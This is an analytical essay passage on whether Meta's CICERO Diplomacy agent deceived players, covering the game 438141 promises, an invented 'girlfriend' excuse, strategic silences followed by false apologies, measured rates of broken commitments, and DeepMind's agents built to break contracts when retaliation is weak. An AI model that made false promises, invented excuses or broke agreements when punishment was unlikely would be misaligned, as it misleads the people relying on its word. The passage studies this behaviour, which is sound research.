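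The explanation that CICERO changed its mind only works if France's options were close in value. If helping Germany was clearly better for France, a few friendly words from England would not have changed CICERO's plan, and its promise to England contradicted that plan when it was made.

CICERO may also have had more than one plan at a time. The team had the planner choose a single set of orders for CICERO in each conversation, to keep its messages consistent with its moves. But in the league each conversation ran on its own machine, so the machine writing to England may have been using a plan that the machine writing to Germany had already replaced. This could explain conflicting promises made within the half-minute or so it took to write a message, but not a promise that CICERO did not retract for the rest of the turn.

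The promise may also have matched no plan. France told England that it would help *if* someone invaded, but CICERO's intents were lists of orders, which could not express a condition. Because all players move at once, France could keep such a promise only by ordering the support before knowing whether an attack was coming. If the message referred to a later turn, CICERO's planning had not covered the promised help.

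### Messages that contradicted the plan

Meta's own tests show that Lewis's claim cannot be true of every message. Experts found that 2 per cent of messages from an early version, and 7 per cent from the finished dialogue model, contradicted the plan behind them. If those rates held in the league, and the team's check for contradictions worked as well there as in testing, about 1 to 3.5 per cent of the messages that passed the check contradicted CICERO's plan. That would be roughly 50 to 180 of the 5,277 messages it sent.

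This estimate is crude because the 7 per cent comes from hand-picked situations, the early version was weaker than the final one, and other filters probably removed some of the same messages. Even so, the estimate makes it hard to maintain that every promise was sincere when CICERO sent it.

A message that contradicts the plan may still be unintentional. The best evidence for this view is a Diplomacy expert's review of five games that CICERO played against copies of itself. The expert read the messages the check had blocked and found no contradiction that would have helped CICERO. Most of the blocked messages were not clear contradictions, and the bad ones were poorly or vaguely written. If CICERO had often produced useful lies, some should have been among them. But the review was small, and it covered only messages that the check had caught, in games with no human player to mislead.

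The check was also poorly suited to a case like the one in game 438141. It estimated how likely CICERO's planned orders were, given its conversations with every player, including Germany. People who plot against a neighbour often reassure the neighbour first. A model trained on human games could therefore still predict the attack after the plot with Germany and the promise to England, in which case the promise would pass the check.

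A second gap was that the check ignored any drop in probability of up to half a percentage point. If an attack already looked less likely than that, no message could lower its probability enough to set off the check. These are surprise attacks, the kind a player would most want to hide with reassuring messages.

The value filter and this check would usually agree on messages to an ally, but they could conflict when CICERO was about to attack the recipient. The check then favoured honest messages, while the value filter favoured reassuring ones.

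CICERO could therefore have come close to premeditated deception. For example, it might have planned to help Germany, but the language model departed from the plan, as it did in a small share of cases, and wrote a promise to England. If the check for contradictions missed the promise, the value filter could then have predicted that England would believe it and leave its fleet exposed, and kept the message. Even then, "premeditated" would be too strong, because the value filter removed only the worst candidate messages. It would have let the lie through without selecting for it.

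The last message to Germany reveals less about CICERO's plan than it seems to, even though it looks like a confession and is the most damaging line in the exchange. The language model's input contained all six of CICERO's conversations, including the promise to England, and human plotters often write this kind of thing to each other. The intent consisted only of moves and did not represent what England believed. The remark is good evidence that by the third message, what CICERO told Germany no longer fitted its promise to England, but it can't show whether the two had fitted one message earlier.

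Park and colleagues are therefore wrong that the order of the messages rules out a change of mind. They may still be right about what happened, because the double reversal would require a coincidence and contradictory messages did get through. On either reading, CICERO urged Germany to attack without correcting its promise to England, which is at least withholding by the definitions used earlier.

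### The demilitarised zone

In the same game, France agreed with England on a demilitarised zone and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England. Park and colleagues present this as betrayal but do not say that CICERO planned it from the start. The order of events easily fits a change of mind.

Even so, it isn't clear that CICERO ever planned to break the agreement. An agreement to demilitarise a zone covers several turns. CICERO's orders for the current turn may have kept its units out of the zone, in which case the agreement was accurate for that turn. For later turns, it had only its imitation model's predictions. The team took this shortcut to save time, reasoning that later positions were too uncertain for careful planning to matter much.

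CICERO had probably not decided whether to keep the part of the agreement that England cared about most. In this it resembles players who agree to every proposal and decide later what to do. The traditional definition does not count such players' promises as lies, but knowing this would not have helped England.

### Austria and Russia

In another game, CICERO played Austria and made a non-aggression agreement with Russia, a human player, then attacked Russia. Russia asked why and said that Austria was now obviously a threat to everyone. CICERO answered that, to be honest, it had expected Russia to take the guaranteed gains in Turkey and then stab Austria.

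A human player who says this is describing a change of mind, made to pre-empt an attack. CICERO's planner forecast Russia's moves and may have predicted a Russian attack. If so, the explanation was correct, but largely by luck, because the language model received the orders that the planner had chosen without the forecasts or values that led to them. It sent Russia the kind of message that a strong human player writes after stabbing someone. Bakhtin and colleagues report that CICERO's intents could not control how it explained its own actions, and that the dialogue model had little ability to explain the reasoning behind a complex set of moves.

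Park and colleagues write that CICERO was explaining "its deception", but the exchange they print is only evidence that CICERO broke an agreement. It doesn't show what CICERO was planning when it made the agreement. CICERO may not have changed its mind either. Its models usually received only the last few turns of conversation, so it could have lost track of an older agreement, much as a person might forget it. Neither side in the dispute discusses this third explanation.

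The reply to Russia raises a separate problem. It opens with "To be honest" and gives a reason that CICERO could not check. If the planner had predicted that Russia would keep the peace, the reply was false and would have misled Russia about whether it could trust Austria again. Lewis's rule did not cover such statements, because they don't describe a planned move.

### The girlfriend

The last example, which is unrelated to moves, came after CICERO's infrastructure failed for ten minutes. When the program returned, a player asked where it had been, and CICERO replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues took the exchange from Emily Dinan, one of CICERO's developers, who had made it public in 2022, so Meta's team was not hiding it.

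Neither side's account of plans explains the girlfriend excuse, because CICERO had no plan about a girlfriend to carry out or change. A person might write the same excuse after ten minutes away from a game, and the team's list of banned phrases was meant to reduce this kind of invented small talk.

The statement was false, and Park and colleagues suggest that it may have helped CICERO by making the player more confident that they were dealing with a human. But nothing in the program represented the fact that it was not human, so it is hard to say that CICERO took the statement to be false. People at Meta knew that CICERO was a bot and had chosen not to tell players, and the excuse supported a false belief that they wanted to preserve for the experiment. If someone deceived this player on purpose, it was the experimenters, although nobody had asked CICERO to invent the excuse.

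This example is the weakest evidence of strategy, but it shows most clearly that "largely honest" described only part of what CICERO wrote. The team had tied what CICERO said about its moves to the moves themselves, while the rest of its messages depended on imitating human players and a list of banned words.

### A rule that left too much room

Suppose Lewis was right and every message matched CICERO's plan at the moment CICERO sent it. Critics have argued that this rule was still too loose to prevent deception, because it covers only that moment. An agent could promise support, drop the idea ten seconds later and attack, and it could do this every turn without breaking the rule. People usually assume that an intention will last unless there is a reason to give it up. A plan that the program recalculates after every message may not last long enough to count as an intention.

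The rule has a worse flaw, because CICERO replanned after the messages it *sent* as well as those it received. In the earlier example, CICERO, playing Germany, sincerely plans to support France into Belgium and says so. The planner then runs again with that message in the conversation. It now predicts that France will probably move its army out of Burgundy towards Belgium, giving up the chance to support it in place. An attack on Burgundy has become more attractive because France believes the promise. If the attack is now worth slightly more than keeping the promise, CICERO switches to it.

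In this sequence, CICERO never says anything it doesn't plan to do. It doesn't plan the betrayal in advance, because it doesn't consider how its own plan might change after a message. France still loses Burgundy, just as it would have to a deliberate liar. The only new information behind the "change of mind" is that the other player is likely to trust CICERO. Nobody has shown that this happened in a particular league game, but nothing in the published design would have prevented it. The design discouraged it only through a small bonus for acting in line with the conversation.

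An honest person in Germany's position would either keep the promise, even though breaking it would now help Germany, or tell France that the deal was off. CICERO had no rule that made it do either, and its value filter tended to remove warnings of an attack. In the examples that Park and colleagues give, CICERO never warns the other player before breaking an agreement.

The timing of CICERO's silences was not a tactic either, because the model that determined whether CICERO wrote to a player did not receive CICERO's plan as input. So neither a planned attack on England nor a lapsed promise could affect whether it wrote to England. The team had tuned the model on 59 messages that annotators had sorted by whether they deserved a reply.

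Some critics go further and say that CICERO exploited the loophole, as AI systems sometimes do when they satisfy their goals in unintended ways. Park and colleagues similarly conclude that AI systems can "unexpectedly learn to deceive" even when people try to make them honest. CICERO's training does not support this very well. It learned to value positions by playing against itself without messages, so it never received a reward for a successful lie. It learned to write by imitating people, some of whom were lying. It could learn the wording of false promises from those people and the value of stabbing a neighbour from self-play, but it never learned in training that a false promise makes the stab more valuable. That connection existed only during play, in the value filter and the replanning.

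CICERO's designers wanted its messages to match its current plan, and they mostly achieved that. They did not try to make it keep its word, so it is misleading to say that it defeated their attempts to make it honest. Park and colleagues have good reason to say that keeping commitments is an essential skill for an honest deal-maker, and that CICERO lacked it. Readers of the *Science* article could easily have taken "largely honest and helpful" to include that skill.

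Meta has not offered a detailed answer to the examples. When the paper came out in *Patterns* in May 2024, the company told reporters that CICERO was purely a research project, trained only to play Diplomacy, and that it had no plans to use the work in its products. This reply addresses risk but does not explain what happened in game 438141. Bakhtin and colleagues had similarly acknowledged in 2022 that a conversational agent might learn to manipulate people and that someone could use similar methods for fraud, but noted that any manipulation through CICERO's intents was limited to plans in a board game.

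### What CICERO's own records could settle

Outsiders have based their arguments about game 438141 on the messages, but CICERO's internal record of its plans would be much better evidence. The intent behind the promise to England would be the most useful part of that record, because it would distinguish between explanations that fit the transcript equally well.

| CICERO's plan when it wrote to England | What the promise was |
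|---|---|
| Support the English fleet in the North Sea | Sincere, and CICERO changed its plan afterwards |
| Help Germany take the North Sea | False when CICERO made it |
| No relevant order, because the promise concerned a later turn | A promise with no plan behind it |
| Support for England on one machine and help for Germany on another | Sincere on one machine and already out of date on the other |

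In the second case, the purpose of the promise would still be unclear. The value filter's scores could help by showing whether the promise ranked well because England was likely to leave its fleet exposed. If most of the candidate messages that CICERO rejected also promised support, the language model was probably following something in the conversation, whereas if only one did, a random slip is more likely. Exact times would show whether the two machines could have been out of sync.

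The intent behind the third message also matters. If CICERO's orders had switched back to helping Germany by then, a researcher could check the records for the message that came just before the switch. A new offer from Germany would be an ordinary reason for CICERO to change its mind. If the switch followed directly from CICERO's own promise to England, then making the promise had created the opportunity to break it.

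Meta has not made this easy to check. Bakhtin and colleagues deposited the data behind their figures and tables in the public repository Zenodo, but their description of the archive does not mention logged intents. Nobody appears to have published a check of the intents for this game or the other exhibits.

Rerunning CICERO could give part of the answer without the original records. Meta released the code, and Wongkamjan and colleagues have since run the program in new games. Someone could load the position from game 438141, give the program the conversations up to the moment before it wrote to England, and run the planner several hundred times. Because the planner contains random steps, this would produce a range of plans but could not show which one CICERO actually had. If almost none of the plans included support for England, the change-of-mind defence would be very hard to believe. If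 a third or a half did, Park and colleagues would lose their best example of premeditation.

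## How often did CICERO break its word, compared with human players?

Park and colleagues chose their examples because they looked deceptive, so the examples can't show how common such behaviour was. For their 2024 paper, Wongkamjan and colleagues tried to measure how common it was by running new games between humans and copies of CICERO. They found that CICERO broke a stated commitment in 0.76 per cent of its messages to humans. Humans did so in 1.2 per cent of their messages to CICERO and 1.5 per cent of those to each other. But CICERO wrote about twice as many messages as a human player, so each broke about the same number of commitments per game.

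### The games

The researchers recruited players from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours. Each game had two to four humans, and copies of CICERO filled the other seats. Across 24 games, humans held 69 seats and CICERO held 99. Players had ten minutes for each movement turn, twice as long as in Meta's league, and games usually ended after fourteen of these turns.

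Unlike Bakhtin and colleagues, Wongkamjan and colleagues told players in advance that machines were taking part, and asked them to guess which opponents were machines. They scored the guesses from 0 to 1, penalising both missed machines and humans mistaken for machines. The average score was 0.58 after the first movement turn and 0.81 by the end of the game. So for much of each game, people had a fair idea which opponents were machines, and they may have written to them differently.

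Before each negotiation, the human players entered their planned orders, and the researchers logged CICERO's. The humans also marked every message they sent as a truth, a lie or neutral, and every message they received as a truth or a lie. A lie could be a broken commitment, a false claim about another player, hedging about an alliance or anything else that felt deceptive. CICERO did not label its own messages, so the study has a count of the commitments its orders broke but not of its lies.

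The players exchanged 27,665 messages, of which CICERO sent 20,270 and humans 7,395.

CICERO won 20 of the 24 games. It held about four of the seven seats in a typical game, so it would have won about 14 games if everyone had been equally strong. As Austria, it averaged 7.9 supply centres at the end of the game, against 1.0 for humans playing Austria. For Italy the averages were 4.1 and 3.9.

### From messages to moves

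To check promises against orders, the researchers had to work out which moves each message referred to. They used abstract meaning representation, a notation that reduces a sentence to who does what to whom. Suppose England tells Germany that it could take St Petersburg from Sweden next turn, and adds, "I will support you there." England hasn't named a unit, but someone looking at the board can tell that its fleet in Norway is supposed to support a German fleet moving from the Skagerrak to Sweden.

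The team trained a language model on utterances it had annotated from the earlier human-only games. The model's output scored 22.8 out of 100 for agreement with the human annotations before this training and 61.9 after it. Adding the sender and recipient, replacing pronouns with country names and spelling out abbreviated provinces raised the score to 66.6, which still left about a third of the content unmatched.

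The team then applied two formulas, in which I stands for the orders a player planned before the negotiation and F for that player's final orders.

- Broken commitment = 1 if a move *a* that the player committed to is not in F, and 0 otherwise.
- Persuasion = 1 if a move *a* that someone else suggested is in F but not in I, and 0 otherwise.

In the example, England suggests that Germany move to Sweden, and Germany agrees. If the German fleet attacks Norway instead, Germany has broken a commitment. If Germany had planned to enter the North Sea but goes to Sweden, England has persuaded it. If Germany had already planned to go to Sweden, the second formula gives 0.

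The formula for broken commitments leaves out I, so it can't separate a lie from a change of mind.

### The rates

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CICERO to human | 6,960 | 53 | 0.76% |
| CICERO to CICERO | 13,319 | 77 | 0.58% |
| Human to CICERO | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| Human to human | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |

(The rows add up to 41 more messages than the published total.)

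Per message, CICERO broke commitments to humans about half as often as humans broke them to each other. A gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance if every message were independent, but the messages come from only 24 games, and all 98 human breaches come from 69 seats. A few people who broke their word unusually often could therefore account for much of the difference.

Human players labelled 318 of their own messages as lies, or 4.3 per cent, close to the rate of just under 5 per cent in the earlier human-only games. They sent 273 of these lies to CICERO and 45 to other humans. Wongkamjan and colleagues report these as 3.7 and 0.6 per cent, but they divide both numbers by all 7,395 human messages. Dividing by the number of messages sent to each kind of recipient gives about 5.3 per cent for CICERO and 2.0 per cent for humans. People were thus more than twice as likely to lie to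 CICERO as to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest this may be because players thought CICERO would not hold a grudge.

Yet the same people broke slightly fewer commitments per message to CICERO than to each other. A player can lie about an alliance or a third country without promising any move, and can break a promise they meant when they made it, so the rates of lying and of broken commitments need not rise together.

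### What the detector's mistakes do to the figures

To test the detector, experts labelled 4,792 messages from humans and CICERO. The detector flagged 39 of them. The experts agreed with 20 of those flags and found eight more cases that it had missed. Its precision, the share of flags that were right, was 20/39, or 0.51. Its recall, the share of the experts' cases that it found, was 20/28, or 0.71.

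The two kinds of error push the rate in opposite directions. At a precision of 0.51, about 27 of the 53 flags on CICERO's messages to humans were real. If those 27 are 71 per cent of the real cases, there were about 38 in all:

corrected rate = 0.76% × 0.51 / 0.71 ≈ 0.55%

The same correction lowers the human rates to about 0.9 per cent towards CICERO and 1.1 per cent towards other humans. CICERO's corrected rate is about half the rate at which humans broke their word to each other.

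It assumes that the detector was equally precise for CICERO and for people, but the published test combines the two. Many false alarms came from misread sentences. For example, Italy agreed to retreat from Serbia to Budapest if another player dislodged its unit, and the parser recorded this as a promise to move *to* Serbia. Such mistakes could occur in any message, honest or not. If they affected about 0.4 per cent of messages in every group, they would make up a larger share of CICERO's flags, because fewer of its messages were flagged. The corrected rates would then be about 0.5 per cent for CICERO's messages to humans, 1.2 per cent for humans writing to CICERO and 1.6 per cent for humans writing to each other. That gap would be wider than the published one, though it would be narrower if CICERO's sentences were easier to parse than people's.

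The test also rests on only 28 real cases. With samples this small, the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from 0.36 to 0.66, and the true recall from 0.53 to 0.85. Combining the extremes gives CICERO a rate between about 0.3 and 0.95 per cent. CICERO probably broke fewer move-level commitments per message than humans, but the uncertainty is too large for the second decimal place in 0.76 to mean much.

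A larger problem is that the experts missed most of the lies that human players admitted to. In four of the games, the team compared expert labels with senders' labels for 1,611 human messages. Senders had marked 75 as lies and experts identified 16, but only three messages were in both groups. The detector's recall of 0.71 therefore covers only the cases that experts could spot.

The senders of the other 13 messages that the experts identified had *not* marked them as lies. In one game, a human France agreed to keep Burgundy clear and labelled the message true, then moved into Burgundy. In another, England told Germany that it was holding London, also labelled the message true, and moved the army to Edinburgh. Unless these players were dishonest with the researchers too, they changed their minds. Most of the human breaches in this sample were probably not lies when the players wrote them.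 CICERO's messages have no such labels to show what proportion of its breaches were lies when written.

### Deception without a broken move

The detector probably favours CICERO because it counts only promises about the current turn, the kind of statement Bakhtin and colleagues had worked hardest to make accurate. It misses what CICERO wrote about later years, other countries or its own reasons.

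Comparing messages with orders misses some lies, including false promises of alliance. In one game, CICERO, playing Turkey, proposed a partnership to a human Italy, who replied "Of course!" without meaning it. The reply named no move, so there was nothing to compare with Italy's orders. Lies that don't concern moves are common among humans. Only about a third of the lies that Wongkamjan and colleagues later sorted by type concerned moves.

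The detector could also miss broken deals that took many messages to negotiate. It looked back only as far as the previous message, while players often settle a deal over a dozen. In one exchange, Germany and France discussed Norway, Belgium and Spain and agreed to demilitarise their border. Germany then moved into the Ruhr, which the deal was supposed to keep empty, and the detector missed it. The formula also doesn't cover promises about the next year, because it compares each message with one turn's orders.

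This low rate is compatible with the earlier estimate, based on Meta's tests, that 1 to 3.5 per cent of CICERO's messages contradicted its plan. The two figures can differ because Meta's experts could count any contradiction they noticed, including vague ones.

The count also doesn't include the times CICERO went silent. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which collects researchers' anecdotes, includes an account by Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on CICERO. He says CICERO stopped writing to a player once it had decided to stab them or do something else they would resent. Its draft messages were honest about its intentions, so the filter for strategically harmful messages rejected them all. Something similar sometimes happened when an ally turned down CICERO's plan and proposed a worse one.

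Zijlstra's account doesn't quite fit the published design, in which the value filter removed only the worst three of eight candidate messages. Other filters may have rejected the other five, or Zijlstra may be remembering a different version. If the account is right, though, a planned attack could stop CICERO from sending messages even though the model that scheduled them never received the plan.

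After such a silence, if CICERO was still working with the player, it often opened the next turn with an apology, saying it hadn't seen their message in time and would otherwise have changed its orders. Zijlstra presumes that CICERO learned this from human games, where people often write the same thing after failing to reply. Players tended to accept the excuse unless CICERO used it on them repeatedly, and CICERO kept both the ally and the better position.

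The excuse would normally have been false, because CICERO recalculated its plan whenever a message arrived. The excuse wasn't a promise about a move, and the silence before it was withholding, so neither would count towards the 0.76 per cent. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) classifies CICERO as deceptive partly because its filter concealed hostile plans, and judges a system by what it leads people to accept, regardless of what its developers intended. A rate based on this standard would have to include silences and excuses, which Wongkamjan and colleagues did not count.

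### Why people distrusted CICERO more

Humans suspected CICERO of lying in 14.4 per cent of the messages they received from it (1,005 of 6,960), and suspected other humans in 7.1 per cent (162 of 2,276). Yet humans broke their commitments more often than CICERO did.

Players' suspicions were mostly wrong. In the messages between humans, players voiced 162 suspicions and correctly identified five of the 45 lies. The same number of random guesses would have caught about three. In a sample of 1,868 received messages, players suspected 289, and experts agreed with them on five of those.

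People may have distrusted anything they took for a machine. In a survey after the games, people agreed in 45 per cent of 42 responses that human players had communicated transparently, and in 17 per cent that the AI players had. CICERO's writing may also have put them off. In an interview with Lee (2024), in *Deception, Persuasion, and AI*, Jonathan May, a co-author of the study, criticised CICERO for repeating things Diplomacy players had said before and said its talk was "not reflective of what it's actually doing".

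If that were true of everything CICERO wrote, it should have broken far more commitments than humans did. May's remark fits the data better as a description of the messages in which CICERO didn't promise a specific move. CICERO's orders usually matched the moves it had promised, but it also sent many friendly, vague or muddled messages that did not correspond to any plan. A person who reads "Let's work together" from a neighbour and then sees that neighbour's armies approach has some reason for suspicion, even though the neighbour hasn't broken a specific promise. The study can't show how much of the extra suspicion of CICERO was justified by such messages and how much was prejudice against machines.

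### Did anyone act on what CICERO wrote?

A false promise helps the liar only if it affects what another player does. Humans and CICERO both suggested moves to other players in about 8 per cent of their messages, but CICERO's suggestions were less successful.

| Sender and recipient | Suggestions that changed the recipient's orders |
|---|---|
| Human to human | 21.1% |
| CICERO to human | 10.9% |
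| Human to CICERO | 8.6% |
| CICERO to CICERO | 7.0% |

The detector was better at this task, with a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.72. Still, the comparison may be unfair to CICERO, because it usually proposed moves that it already expected the recipient to consider. If a player was planning the move anyway, CICERO's proposal did not count as persuasion.

More importantly for deception, the formula leaves out reassurance. When CICERO promised to protect England's fleet in the North Sea, an attacker could benefit because England might leave the fleet as it was. The formula counts a lie that stops someone from changing their orders as a failure to persuade.

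Wongkamjan and colleagues also tested whether messages helped CICERO win. They ran 180 games in which all seven players were copies of CICERO. In each game, three randomly chosen copies could send messages and the other four could not. The three could use full natural language in 60 games and could send only messages about moves in another 60. In the last 60, the program replaced their messages with random ones from old human games, matched for the countries and the year.

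The team then used a regression to separate the effect of the messages from the effect of the country. Playing France added 2.8 supply centres compared with playing Russia, the middling country (95 per cent interval 2.0 to 3.6). Messages about moves only, the most useful kind of communication, added 0.2 centres compared with random messages (−0.5 to 0.9). Neither this difference nor the one between full natural language and random messages was statistically significant.

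This weakens the suggestion by Park and colleagues that lying helped CICERO win, since messages seem to have made little difference to its results. But the interval allows for a gain of nearly one centre, which matters in a game where the average player holds about five. The messages in these games also went to copies of CICERO, which were the hardest players to persuade. Humans may have been easier to fool, and Zijlstra recalls that a false excuse often kept them cooperating. The researchers planned further games in which CICERO could write to humans only about moves, but their paper doesn't include any results from them.

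### Per message, per promise or per game

CICERO sent about 205 messages per seat and humans about 107. Most messages contain no promises, so a player who writes a lot of small talk can break many promises and still have a low rate of broken promises per message.

| Counted per | CICERO | Humans | What the rate is good for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message, to any recipient | 0.64% | 1.3% | Judging how much of a player's talk is broken promises |
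| Promise | Not reported | Not reported | Deciding whether to rely on a promise |
| Seat in one game | 1.3 | 1.4 | Expecting a number of broken promises from one opponent |

By the last of these measures, CICERO's advantage over humans nearly disappears. Both figures come from the detector's uncorrected flags.

An ally deciding whether to trust CICERO would most want to know what share of its promises it broke, but calculating that requires a count of the promises it made. In the annotated human games, about half of the utterances expressed some intention about moves, and 7 per cent described a move in full. If half of CICERO's messages to humans contained a promise, it broke about 1.5 per cent of its promises. If only fully described moves count as promises, and 7 per cent of its messages contained one, it broke about 11 per cent. CICERO would be a very reliable ally at the first figure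 and a much less reliable one at the second, and the published rate is consistent with both.

Niculae and colleagues used a different unit, the relationship, which may include dozens of messages and a single betrayal. Their high rate of broken friendships is therefore compatible with a very low rate of betrayal per message.

The examples that Park and colleagues found are also consistent with these rates. If CICERO had broken commitments at the published rate in Meta's league, its 5,277 messages would have included about 40 broken commitments, or about 29 at the corrected rate. That is roughly one per game, which is more than enough for a reader of the transcripts to find some striking cases. The true number may have been different, because the league had shorter turns and players who didn't know about CICERO. Several of Park and colleagues' examples would not have been counted, since the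 girlfriend excuse wasn't about a move and the non-aggression agreement with Russia may not have named one.

A low rate of broken promises doesn't make a particular betrayal less deliberate or less damaging. Zijlstra attributes CICERO's general honesty to the usual advice to lie sparingly. Skilled human liars also follow that advice, so they would break few promises per message.

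## What happened when agents were built to break agreements?

In a study published in *Nature Communications* in December 2022, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built some Diplomacy agents to break agreements and others to punish them for it. The agents exchanged formal contracts about moves, so a program could detect exactly when an agent broke one. The contract-breakers beat agents that always complied, but punishment greatly reduced their advantage. Much of the uncertainty about CICERO's promises arises because it made them in English, so a researcher has to work out what a message promised before checking whether the player did it. Wongkamjan and colleagues, who adapted the DeepMind study's term "broken commitment" to free text, built a detector that was right about only half of the breaches it flagged.

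### Contracts instead of conversation

Earlier Diplomacy programs could also make formal deals. BANDANA, a software framework for negotiating agents, represents a promised order as a year, a season and the order itself. *Agent Madoff* (2019), which presents an agent for this framework, gives the example of France promising to support a move from Vienna to Galicia in Spring 1903. BANDANA doesn't let players break a deal, so agents can rely on every deal they make, but researchers can't use the framework to study betrayal.

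DeepMind started from its own agents for no-press Diplomacy, which is played without messages. These agents have to guess each other's moves in order to help each other, because support for another power's move is wasted unless that power orders that move. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) reports that its training method made DeepMind's earlier agents support other powers' moves more often, but also made them less peaceful.

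A contract removes guesswork by restricting the orders a player may give. Bachrach and Kramár (2022) describe their study in *AI for the board game Diplomacy*. In their example, the Red player may not move from Ruhr to Burgundy and must move from Piedmont to Marseilles. A two-sided version also restricts the Green player, who must make a move between Brest and Gascony.

The agents negotiated under two sets of rules. In the Mutual Proposal Protocol, players reach a deal by proposing it to each other. In the Propose-Choose Protocol, they first make proposals and then choose among them. Bachrach and Kramár draw the same conclusions from both.

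### How an agent values a contract

An agent can't calculate exactly what a contract is worth, because the result also depends on what the other players do. DeepMind's agents estimated it by simulation:

1. The agent assumes that both players have signed the contract and will give only the orders it allows.
2. It simulates the next turn many times, with different possible orders for the players.
3. It estimates how good the resulting positions are for itself and for its partner.
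4. It compares these estimates with what each could expect without the contract.

To choose among deals that help both players, the agents used the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule from game theory. For Red and Green, it selects the contract with the highest value of

(u_R − d_R) × (u_G − d_G)

where u_R and u_G are what the two players can expect with the contract, and d_R and d_G are what they can expect without it. Suppose each has a 14 per cent chance of winning without a deal. One contract would raise Red's chance to 20 per cent and Green's to 15, so the product of their gains is 6 × 1 = 6. Another would raise both to 17 per cent, for a product of 3 × 3 = 9. The rule picks the second contract, even though the first adds more in total, because multiplying the gains penalises a lopsided deal. CICERO, by contrast, ignored its partner's gain when it chose among plausible proposals.

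The simulation assumes that both players keep to the contract. This is safe when the software enforces contracts, but if one player can break them, the other may sign a contract that looks good in every simulation and end up worse off.

### Which agents won

DeepMind compared types of agent by the ratio of their win rates, so a ratio of 2 means that one type won twice as often as the other.

| Agent | What it does | Result |
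|---|---|---|
| Baseline Negotiator | Signs contracts and always keeps them | Significantly outperformed agents that could not communicate |
| Simple Deviator | Signs contracts, then chooses its moves as if it hadn't | Significantly outperformed Baseline Negotiators |
| Conditional Deviator | Signs contracts, then chooses the best moves against a partner who complies | Overwhelmingly outperformed Baseline Negotiators |
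| Binary Negotiator | Keeps contracts and stops communicating with anyone who breaks one with it | Reduced the Conditional Deviators' advantage |
| Sanctioning Agent | Keeps contracts and tries to harm anyone who breaks one with it | Reduced the Conditional Deviators' advantage further |
| Learned Deviator | Learns over many games when breaking a contract with a Sanctioning Agent pays | Slightly outperformed Sanctioning Agents |

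A Simple Deviator doesn't set out to cheat. When it plays Red in the example, it enters Burgundy only if that looks like a good move. It still has an advantage over Green, because only Green has given up some of its options.

The Conditional Deviator also uses what it learns from the contract about Green's orders. Once Green has signed, Red knows that a particular unit will move between Brest and Gascony, and can plan an attack around it. Germany had the same advantage in the earlier Burgundy example.

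Neither agent is clearly guilty of premeditated deception. The Simple Deviator doesn't plan to break the contract when it signs, because it ignores the contract when choosing its moves. It resembles the human players who agree to everything and decide later. Bachrach and Kramár describe the Conditional Deviator as looking for its best move after the partner has accepted, so it may sign before determining that it will break the contract. CICERO's replanning could similarly have turned a sincere promise into a reason to attack. The Conditional Deviator does this by design, and its results show how much an agent can gain this way against a partner who never responds to a breach.

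### When punishment makes a breach unprofitable

The Binary Negotiator responds to a breach by shunning the violator, which Bachrach and Kramár call a mild reaction. The violator loses only the deals it could have made later. A Sanctioning Agent instead changes its own goal after a breach and tries to lower the violator's chances.

Invented numbers can show the difference. Suppose Germany has signed a contract to stay out of Burgundy, and breaking it would immediately raise Germany's chance of winning by 3 percentage points. If France responds by refusing further contracts, Germany loses 0.25 points for every turn still to be played. If France attacks as well, Germany loses 1 point per turn in total. With n turns left and a cost of c per turn, a breach pays if

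3 > c × n

| Turns left | Net gain if France only stops dealing | Net gain if France also attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.5 | −7 |
| 4 | +2 | −1 |
| 2 | +2.5 | +1 |

Shunning deters Germany only if more than twelve turns remain, while the threat of attack deters it as long as more than three do. With three or fewer left, the game ends before France can do enough damage. Germany can also gain from a breach early in the game if it cripples France. If France can then reduce Germany's score by only 0.2 points a turn, Germany still gains a net 1 point with ten turns left.

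DeepMind trained the Learned Deviators against Sanctioning Agents over many games. They learned to break a contract only when the immediate gain was high enough and the victim's ability to retaliate was low enough. They did so occasionally, late in the game. Calhamer had noticed the same incentive in leading human players who were close to 18 centres.

*Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) proves a related result for a variant of the game that rewards players for keeping few units. In a simplified version, all players can agree to disband their units in a given year and punish anyone who doesn't. No player gains by breaking this agreement alone, unless the agreed year is two years before the last. In that case, a player can attack when the others have no time to retaliate and seize enough undefended centres to come out ahead. Disarming later than that is safe, presumably because the attacker also runs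 out of time.

### What a 99.7 per cent record means

Sanctions led the Learned Deviators to honour more than 99.7 per cent of their contracts. The studies of CICERO don't provide a rate per agreement, and the two kinds of agreement differ too much for a direct comparison. But the Learned Deviators show that even a very low rate of broken agreements can reveal little about an agent. They kept nearly all their contracts because breaking them would have left them too much worse off, and they broke contracts once that was no longer true.

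Sanctions made the agents reliable only while the other side could still retaliate. That reliability may be nearly as good as honesty for an ally in the middle of the game, but it is of very little use to an ally on the last turn. It is therefore a stretch to call such agents honest, although Bachrach and Kramár write that sanctions help keep agents honest, and the publisher's news release on Scimex, *AI designed to communicate and cooperate in Diplomacy board game*, refers to "mostly truthful communication".

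Another advantage of punishment in this setting is that it doesn't require knowing what the violator was thinking. A Sanctioning Agent compares the contract with the orders and responds in the same way to a planned betrayal and a late change of plan. According to Zijlstra, human players often accepted CICERO's false excuses. DeepMind's agents had no way to make or accept excuses.

### Why the threat may not hold

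Retaliation also hurts the player who carries it out. Units that France sends against Germany can't capture centres elsewhere, and the other five players may benefit from the feud. Once Germany has taken Burgundy, France might have a better chance of winning if it didn't retaliate. If Germany expects France to reason like this, the threat won't deter it.

DeepMind's designers first programmed the Sanctioning Agents to retaliate, then examined what might happen if these agents could stop sanctioning when it hurt their own play, or could break contracts themselves. Bachrach and Kramár conclude that this freedom can gradually erode cooperation, and that agents may need to meet repeatedly over several games or have a way to track reputations. Either would help deter late breaches, because a player who breaks a contract on the last turn could still face consequences afterward.

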